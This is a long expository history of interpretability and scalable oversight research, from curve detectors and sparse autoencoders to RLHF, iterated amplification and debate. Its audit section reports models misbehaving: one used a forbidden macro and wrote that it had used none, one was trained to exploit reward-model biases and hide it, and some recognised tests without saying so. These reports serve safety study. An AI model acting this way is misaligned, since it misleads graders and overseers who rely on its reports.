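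In *Curve Detectors*, from 2020, Cammarata and colleagues looked for ways they could be wrong. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. Almost all of its strong responses were to curves. But strong responses are very rare, and the neuron usually fires weakly or not at all. When the team weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total.

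The team attributed much of the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. When they visualized what had triggered the neuron, they saw that many images labeled as having no curves contained faint ones that Cammarata had missed. This explanation may well be right, although a skeptic could object that the team was using one of its own visualization methods to explain away the awkward cases. The detectors were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

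Studying the ten neurons had taken months, though the team had expected it to take a week. Cammarata and colleagues replied that the basics of most groups of neurons are clear at a glance. But this means few of the 3,000 neurons the team counted as understood had gone through similar tests.

Working on a shared model helped again later. *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the range of orientations the neurons detected. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a newer tool for finding features that several neurons share. It repeated the test with artificial curves and found additional detectors that fill the gaps. The later researcher could recognize these as missing only because the earlier team had carefully measured the family of curve detectors.

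### The neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The generated pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to some subtle property common to all three. Olah and colleagues call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* had already reported this neuron in 2017 and concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

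Polysemantic neurons threaten the method of reading weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships that nobody can interpret individually.

"Zoom In" described a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still tell which one is present.

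In Kuhn's terms, this was a serious anomaly because it cast doubt on the neuron, the unit the team worked with every day. Olah and colleagues acknowledged it as a major challenge and hoped someone would find a way to unfold a network into neurons with one meaning each. Meanwhile, they kept working on the neurons they could interpret, as Kuhn would have expected.

### Borrowing the standards of natural science

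"Zoom In" is also where interpretability researchers applied Kuhn to themselves. Tom McGrath of DeepMind had pointed out the parallel, and Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's account of pre-paradigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today". They found the lack of a shared way to judge results particularly challenging. (Lee Sharkey, another interpretability researcher, has since argued that the field was never pre-paradigmatic.)

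Two proposals for judging interpretability methods were already common. Deep learning researchers wanted a benchmark, and human-computer interaction researchers wanted to test the methods on users. Both approaches measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues thought the field also needed a way to establish whether a statement about a network is true. They proposed to borrow one from natural science, with researchers making falsifiable claims about particular networks. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

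This standard works best for very small claims. A circuit of a dozen neurons can be tested rigorously, but safety researchers care about what a whole model will do. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behavior could be broken down into statements about its circuits, but they had not shown that this was possible.

They also answered the complaint that their work was too qualitative. They noted that microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one, including the first picture of a cell. The example shows that a qualitative discovery can found a science, but it doesn't help anyone predict which ones will.

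The curve detectors did, however, work as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. None of the seven tests is specific to curves, and the team reused them on neurons that fire when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These neurons apparently help the network find the edges of objects against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) points out that biologists already knew of curve detectors in animals, but the team had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors.

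### Distill and why it stopped

Ten neurons were an odd subject for a machine learning paper, and much of the evidence was pictures that readers needed to explore. Distill, a journal that formally launched in 2017 with Olah among its editors, was created to publish such work. Its founders believed that explanations, visualizations and interactive articles were undervalued because they did not count as real scientific publications, and that a proper journal could change this.

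Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers after about a year, for only 12 papers. Some articles came with code that ran in a web browser, so a reader could go from a diagram to a new experiment within minutes. For the work on InceptionV1, Distill invented the "thread", a series of short, early-stage articles with comments from outside experts and an open chat channel. The Circuits thread began with "Zoom In" in 2020 and grew to nine articles.

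Outsiders could get involved by asking in the channel for a small project. Olah counted more than 300 members in 2020, but only about 20 were active, and about ten researchers were working on circuits projects. Membership had passed 600 by January 2021. Interest was growing much faster than the number of people doing the research, perhaps because the work required a lot of patience.

In July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus that might become permanent. Distill (2021) explains that they no longer believed in the journal's founding idea. In their view, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and the word "journal" didn't persuade conservative ones. They thought authors were held back by the effort such articles took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required.

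The editors were also exhausted. They were volunteers who sometimes spent 50 hours or more improving an article before having to accept or reject it. Because so few people did this kind of work, the editors wrote a fair share of the articles themselves. Critics accused them of using the journal for self-promotion, so they left some of their own articles unpublished.

Cammarata and colleagues planned three pieces on curves, but the third, a comparison across different networks, is not among the nine articles. It would have tested universality, the claim with the least supporting evidence.

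### The older community in language research

While Olah's team studied an image model, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were already studying how language networks work inside. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts this history. Since at least 2016, NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of what their networks had learned about grammar. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences, and in 2020 the main NLP conference gave interpretability its own track.

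A common method was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict something, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations inside a language model. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information. But critics found that many probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from trained networks, because the classifier was learning the task by itself. NLP researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. They also ran causal tests, changing something inside the network to see whether the output changed.

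According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were meeting growing skepticism. "Zoom In" mentions only the "mechanistic implementations" of neurons. The distinction made sense for image networks, where Saphra and Wiegreffe call the approach crucial and novel. In 2021, members of the team who had moved to Anthropic, a new AI company, turned to language models. Their approach continued work that NLP researchers had been doing for years, though the newcomers mostly didn't know it.

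The newcomers repeated old arguments about when a correlation between a neuron and a concept is meaningful. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, joked that it was the "time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Their rediscovery of activation patching is easy to check. In this causal test, a researcher replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a different input. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited the test to a 2022 paper, but two NLP groups had used it in 2020.

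The two communities had little contact. Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning because they feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it might speed up dangerous AI. Mechanistic researchers also rarely came to NLP venues, even when invited, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note in their slides. As a result, many NLP researchers didn't know the new community existed.

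Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side, and some of their evidence for the conflict comes from social media posts. Most of their examples date from after 2021, so the charge of rediscovery applies less to the work on InceptionV1. The team behind that work did seek outside criticism, but from neuroscientists. One of them, Brian Wandell, persuaded the team to pay attention to families of neurons, which became central to the work on curves.

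The newcomers' most distinctive contribution was the aim of recovering a network's whole algorithm from its weights. A probe can only detect something the researcher has already thought of, such as nouns. Studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron revealed features nobody had thought to look for. Rebuilding a circuit by hand is also a more demanding test than predicting a label. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability far more popular and with explaining how pairs of components in language models work together, when earlier research had mostly described components one at a time.

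The effect of the separation is harder to measure, and nobody has estimated how much work it wasted. NLP researchers had learned from probing that impressive results need controls, and people who didn't read their papers had to learn this again. New researchers were especially likely to miss the lesson, since popular guides to the field often began their history of language research in 2021 or 2022.

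Relations never became as bad as those between cryonicists and cryobiologists. Many NLP researchers instead began to call their own research mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for mechanistic work.

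## Interpretability since 2021, from superposition to the dispute over its goals

The Anthropic researchers who turned to language models in 2021 could not simply repeat the work on InceptionV1, because nearly all language models are transformers, which have a different design. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds to the numbers in these lists, and the model predicts the next token from the result. Attention layers consist of "heads", which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers contain the neurons and process each token separately.

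### Transformer circuits and induction heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, which made the models simple enough to analyze with algebra. Each attention head reads from a token's residual stream, a running list of numbers, and adds its own output back. Because the outputs are added together, the team could rewrite a whole model as a sum of separate paths from input to prediction and study each path by itself.

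They also split each head into two parts. The QK circuit determines which earlier token the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines how that token changes the prediction. This split explains some odd mistakes. If one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whether the latest word is "in" or "at".

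Two-layer models had learned a more powerful mechanism, which the team named the induction head. When token A appears again in a text where it was earlier followed by token B, an induction head makes the model predict B. It does this together with a head in another layer.

1. A head in the first layer adds to each token's list a record of the token before it. B's list now shows that B came after A.
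2. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer searches for a token whose list shows an A before it, and finds B.
3. The induction head copies B into the prediction.

A one-layer model can't do this, because its heads compare only the two tokens themselves, with no information about which token came before each one. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

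Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later text better by using earlier text. They measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, and tracked it in 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, this gain more than doubled during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. The models also got worse at predicting some words that broke an earlier pattern. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and the models became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

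Induction heads and in-context learning formed at the same time, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the models to test for a causal link. When they changed the design so that a single head could use the previous token, one-layer models also gained the ability to learn in context. When they removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, nearly all of the in-context learning disappeared. They had no removal experiments for their largest models and called their evidence there correlational. But in a model with 13 billion parameters, they found a head that copied random sequences and also matched words across English, French and German, which makes it plausible that the same mechanism performs more abstract tasks in large models.

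Anyone with an openly available model could use these results immediately. They could feed the model a random sequence twice, look for heads that attend to the right place, and compare findings with someone studying a different model. But the results didn't cover the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues thought the clearest way to understand those layers required neurons with one meaning each, and they had found few.

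### Three features in two dimensions

Polysemantic neurons, the anomaly from the InceptionV1 work, were thus blocking progress on language models too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to show where such neurons might come from. Each network had to compress many made-up features into fewer numbers and then recover them. Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could check exactly how each network stored them.

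With three equally important features and two numbers to store them in, the best arrangement points the features in directions 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The network stores a set of active features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. This calculation gives −½ for any two of these directions, so each active feature disturbs the readings for the other two, an effect called interference. A function called ReLU then turns negative readings into zero.

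| Active features | Stored pair | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers one active feature perfectly and two at half strength, but three cancel out. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.7% of inputs. A network that stored two features exactly and ignored the third would miss the third on 5% of inputs. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle fails on half of all inputs. Networks without ReLU would keep the −0.5 readings as errors, and they never gain from storing more features than they have dimensions.

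Elhage and colleagues saw superposition appear as they made features rarer. The features settled into pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, a pattern the team suspected might occur only in toy models. Superposition was an older idea, and neuroscientists and mathematicians had long studied closely related ones. The team contributed a demonstrated case of superposition and an account of when to expect it. If large models work the same way, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. The team did not settle on a definition of a feature, which caused trouble later.

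### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding those directions. Lee Sharkey and colleagues tried them on the problem in 2022, and two other groups, one of them at Anthropic, applied them to language models in 2023. The autoencoder is a small separate network. It takes a list of activations *x* from the model and computes the strengths *f* of a large number of candidate features, often many times more than *x* has entries. It then tries to rebuild *x* from those strengths:

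$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d.$$

In the classic version, training adjusts the weights *W* and the offsets *b* to minimize

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. It keeps the features tied to what the model computes. The second term adds up the strengths of all the features, so each active feature increases the loss. Without this term, the autoencoder could rebuild *x* perfectly from meaningless features, since it has more features than it needs. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A high λ leaves few features active on each token but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Each column of *W_d* is one feature's direction, and designers fix the columns' length so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening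 the columns.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers interpret each one afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most. The sparsity penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of real features, a defect called shrinkage. Several groups soon published remedies, such as penalizing the number of active features regardless of their strength.

### Shared tools and problems

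Neel Nanda, who worked on the first transformer papers at Anthropic and later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, did much to open the field to newcomers. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, a free library that loads open models such as GPT-2 and lets the user read or overwrite any activation. At the end of that year he published a list of 200 concrete open problems, rated by difficulty, so a student could choose one and start without knowing anyone in the field.

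Training good sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute, and in 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 of them for its open Gemma 2 models. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can type a sentence and see which features activate. In the summer of 2024, researchers held an interpretability workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and another followed at NeurIPS in 2025.

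In an April 2024 progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that its two main goals were scaling autoencoders and studying how they work. The report included replications and negative results. Groups were now working on defects in one another's methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what remained to be done and had authors from more than ten institutions, including rival AI companies.

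### Splitting, absorption and a practical test

Some of the defects remained. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones, so a single feature for mathematical text might become separate features for algebra and geometry. Small dictionaries miss features, and the features in large ones can often be broken down further, so no dictionary size seems to give a network's basic units.

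Feature absorption is worse for anyone who wants to rely on a feature. Suppose one feature marks words that begin with S and another marks the word "short". The autoencoder would normally activate both on "short" and incur a penalty for each. If the "short" feature's direction already includes some of "begins with S", the autoencoder can activate that feature alone and reduce the penalty. The S feature then fails to activate on "short", an exception that nobody would guess from the texts that activate it most. A feature that seemed to detect deception could similarly miss some cases. Both defects suggest that rewarding sparsity does not always reward the right features.

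Researchers have no list of a real model's true features for checking what an autoencoder finds. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether autoencoders helped with a practical task, recognizing prompts from users who intend harm. They compared two kinds of detector on the activations of a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One was an ordinary linear probe, which combines all the activations and had been used by NLP researchers for years. The other could use only a few autoencoder features. The team expected the second kind to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would be less able to rely on accidental patterns.

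They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested whether the detectors still worked on unfamiliar material, using 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and disguises.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the reverse. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also lost information. A linear probe on their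 reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones than a probe on the original activations.

This comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One of their features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental clues, which helped the linear probe. "Harmful intent" may also be too vague to be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than the probe. Smith and colleagues said their result alone would not have been enough to change course.

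But other groups were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simple methods on many datasets. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but the researchers found no way to consistently improve a set of simple methods by adding autoencoders to it. Less than a year after releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's team deprioritized basic research on autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, though the team still recommended them for exploring puzzling behavior.

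Because a language model's true features are unknown, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but it is troubling that the method does so badly on data where the correct answer is known.

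### Sharkey's two waves and a crisis

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argued that these troubles were a crisis in Kuhn's sense, which only a field with a paradigm can have. He argued that mechanistic interpretability had inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought through networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already held that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can overlap. They had long looked for the stimuli that make a neuron fire most, and had cooled or burned parts of brains to see what stopped working. Both fields also accept similar discoveries as results. Neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

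Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that networks had any understandable structure, so documenting some was a contribution. That wave ended because of polysemantic neurons, which he notes need not have surprised the field, since neuroscientists had perhaps known of them since 1998. The second wave began with *Toy Models of Superposition* and adopted sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. Its unsolved anomalies include feature splitting, feature absorption and the lack of a definition of a feature. He thought Google DeepMind's negative result had pushed the field into crisis.

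Sharkey had helped to start the second wave he was criticizing. He tentatively suggested parameter decomposition as a way out. This method divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should do one job, and the model should need only a few of them for any given input. For example, removing a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should not change the model's output on text about something else. Because the components must add up to the whole model, the method has less freedom than an autoencoder to keep producing finer features. Sharkey stressed that it did not yet work well enough at scale to start a third wave.

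One reader rewrote Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found that most of it still made sense, which suggested that the new idea was close to the old one. Sharkey agreed that parameter decomposition kept most of the second wave's ideas, since its purpose was to solve that wave's anomalies. Other readers doubted that a complete decomposition guarantees much, because it might leave one large component that nobody can explain.

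A reader with a background in neuroscience questioned whether interpretability had inherited its ideas from that field. The reader argued that many of the shared ideas date from decades when neuroscience, psychology and AI were hardly separate, and that scientists in every field remove parts of things to see what happens. Another reader complained that Sharkey had left out the literature on explainable AI, where researchers had discussed many of the same failures. NLP researchers had made a similar complaint, that newcomers were rediscovering probing.

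The simplest objection was that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mostly mean that it lacks a *good* paradigm. Sharkey was happy to use that wording instead. He also granted that the label fits better if the field is seen as part of machine learning, and doubted that the question mattered much for what anyone should do.

Sharkey is persuasive about the years from 2022 to 2025, when researchers shared a tool and spent their time fixing it, much as Kuhn's normal scientists do. He is less convincing about the wider paradigm. Researchers can accept every inherited idea on his list and still disagree about whether finding an interpretable feature is an achievement if a simple probe performs the same task better. This was the main dispute in the field by late 2025.

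### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, presented one side of the dispute over the field's goals. The team said that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It proposed measuring progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that stand in for a real safety goal. Projects could still begin from curiosity, but the team recommended limiting the time for exploration and then checking the results on a proxy task. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only if these fail.

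In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognize when it was being tested. In that work, steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations) had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda had already given up hope of complete reverse engineering. In an interview with Wiblin that July, he described a more modest aim of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and letting other safety methods cover what is missed.

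The sharpest reply, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that this standard will crowd out work aimed at understanding models. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and if that work has to compete with methods that ignore them, only projects that score well will survive, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that the biggest breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for their use. Before developing their theories, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how those theories would change the world.

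The history of autoencoders supports Google DeepMind's position. Kantamneni's group pointed out in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that most studies had judged autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, and few had compared them carefully with simple methods. Researchers could improve those scores for years without knowing whether the tool was useful. Yet induction heads, one of the main results that later researchers learned from, would probably have failed a test of usefulness in 2022 because they helped nobody catch a misbehaving model. Google DeepMind's allowance for exploration partly answers this objection, but only for discoveries that show some use before the time runs out.

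### Natural language autoencoders and pre-release audits

As of late 2026, nobody can reverse engineer an entire large language model, but Anthropic uses interpretability to examine models before it releases them. One of its newest tools replaces the sparse autoencoder's fixed dictionary of features with a few paragraphs of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with copies of the model under study. One copy receives a single activation and describes it in ordinary words. A second, shortened copy is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

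This goal alone doesn't require the text to be readable, let alone true. The team first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalized the writer for drifting too far. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but their text also contained fabricated details, such as the name of a chronicle that never appeared in a passage about Korean historical records. The general theme was right more often than the details, and claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more reliable.

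During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped explain why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before any Russian appeared in the answer. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained faulty examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language, and they found such examples.

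In another case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and a separate analysis of causal links between sparse autoencoder features supported this. Sparse autoencoders, the older method, were therefore still useful for checking the newer one.

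In a more worrying case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had used none. The descriptions presented that line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Auditors also want to know whether a model recognizes a test, since it may behave better when it does. The researchers ran Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and counted the transcripts in which at least one description treated the situation as a test. That share exceeded 5% on ten evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing evaluations. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the method detected less awareness than the model expressed in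 its own words, apparently because the team sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

In the most demanding trial, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Anthropic had trained it to exploit the known biases of its reward model and to hide that it did so. The agents could succeed without seeing the model's training data when they used natural language autoencoders, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

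*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that these tools fail by the standards of both sides of the dispute, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this objection. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time, so the description had evidently captured something that influenced the output. But the team could measure how often descriptions invented things only for claims about the text in front of the model, which anyone can check. Auditors most need claims about what the model suspects or intends, and they still have to seek confirmation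 of those by other means.

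## Scalable oversight to 2021, before models could take part

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated scalable oversight mainly as a problem of limited human time. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, also worried about tasks that people can't judge no matter how much time they have. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) called these tasks "beyond human scale".

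One of their examples is designing a city's transit system. Nobody can reliably tell from the plans which of two designs is better, and it takes about ten years to see how one turns out. Developers could train an AI on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a capable system might learn to get high ratings by manipulating users.

Between 2017 and 2020, a small group, mostly at OpenAI, worked on both problems. They largely solved the shortage of time, and their solution became a standard part of building AI products. They also produced several proposals and one important negative result on tasks that people can't judge.

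### Learning from comparisons

Most people can't do a backflip or write a formula that rewards one, but they can recognize one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this ability to train agents in simulated worlds. Its method runs three processes at the same time.

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward that a second network predicts.
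2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip. The person can also call them equal or skip the pair.
3. The second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices.

To connect rewards with choices, the team assumed that people usually prefer the clip with more total reward. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards that the model predicts for two clips, added up over each clip, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

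$$\hat P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

$$-\sum \log \hat P(\text{the person's actual choice}),$$

which penalizes confident wrong predictions most. The team also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

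A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. They also tested the method with paid contractors on tasks whose real reward they knew but hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that could see the real reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game the agent never got past the first level.

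People had to give feedback throughout training. When the team collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies were very long.

Earlier work on learning from human ratings had handled only much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues' new method needed feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. Reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little money.

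### How the method became ordinary practice

By 2020, Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI were using comparisons to train language models to write better summaries. OpenAI then used the method, by then called RLHF, to make models follow instructions. ESSEC Metalab, a French business school's AI center, notes that OpenAI also used it to train ChatGPT to refuse questions such as how to build a bomb.

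Companies had good commercial reasons to adopt RLHF. A model that does what users ask is easier to sell, the labels are cheap, and an engineer can use the method without any interest in superintelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) still includes RLHF in safety research, but lists it with ordinary fine-tuning on written examples.

RLHF doesn't help when the person comparing the outputs can't tell which is better. OpenAI had already seen a simple case, in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behavior because it looked right in the flat video people judged. The same could happen with a plausible but wrong answer to a physics question. Christiano and his colleagues hoped to solve this by having AI systems help the person judging them.

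### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person trains an AI system by answering questions with the system's own help.

1. The person receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and gives it to a copy of the current system.
2. After several subquestions, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The system learns to give that final answer directly, without going through the subquestions.
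4. The person repeats the process with the improved system, which can now help with harder questions.

Suppose a person is asked which of two transit designs is better. They might ask which is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question leads to questions about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the maintenance question leads to questions about what similar systems spend. Someone also has to decide how much disruption a cheaper system is worth. Christiano and colleagues hoped the AI system would learn such value judgments from how people combine the answers, since no outside measure of a good design exists.

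People don't have to split questions efficiently. If several copies and a person together do even slightly better than one copy alone, the system has something to learn from. But the method fails if people can't split a question in a way that helps.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training process on five artificial tasks. In one, a table links each of 64 items to another, and the system must find where an item leads after a given number of steps. Two steps are easy to look up. Once the system has learned to jump two steps, it can answer a four-step question by making two such jumps, and then an eight-step question by making two four-step jumps.

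On all five tasks, the system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. The experiments showed that the training was stable. But a short program split the questions instead of a person, so, as the paper acknowledges, the experiments did not show whether people can break down real questions.

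*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, also from 2018, proposed a related method called recursive reward modeling. People first train assistants by ordinary reward learning, then use those assistants to help judge a more capable system. The paper was more a research agenda than a result. Its first author, Jan Leike, had worked on the backflip experiment.

### Debate and its theory

In debate, copies of a system compete instead of cooperating as they do in amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed showing a question to two AI systems, which each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave more true and useful information, and each system learns only to win.

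For example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice has no good reply, Bob wins. The judge hasn't heard every argument, but if Alice and Bob are expert debaters who chose their strongest ones, the outcome is evidence about the arguments they left out. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

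They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, *H* can answer the problems in a class called P. If a single AI system offers evidence that *H* can check, *H* can settle problems in a larger class, NP. With one reply from an opponent, Alice wins if

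$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, if she has an argument *x* for which no reply *y* changes the judge's verdict on the question *q*. Longer debates add more alternating turns. If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

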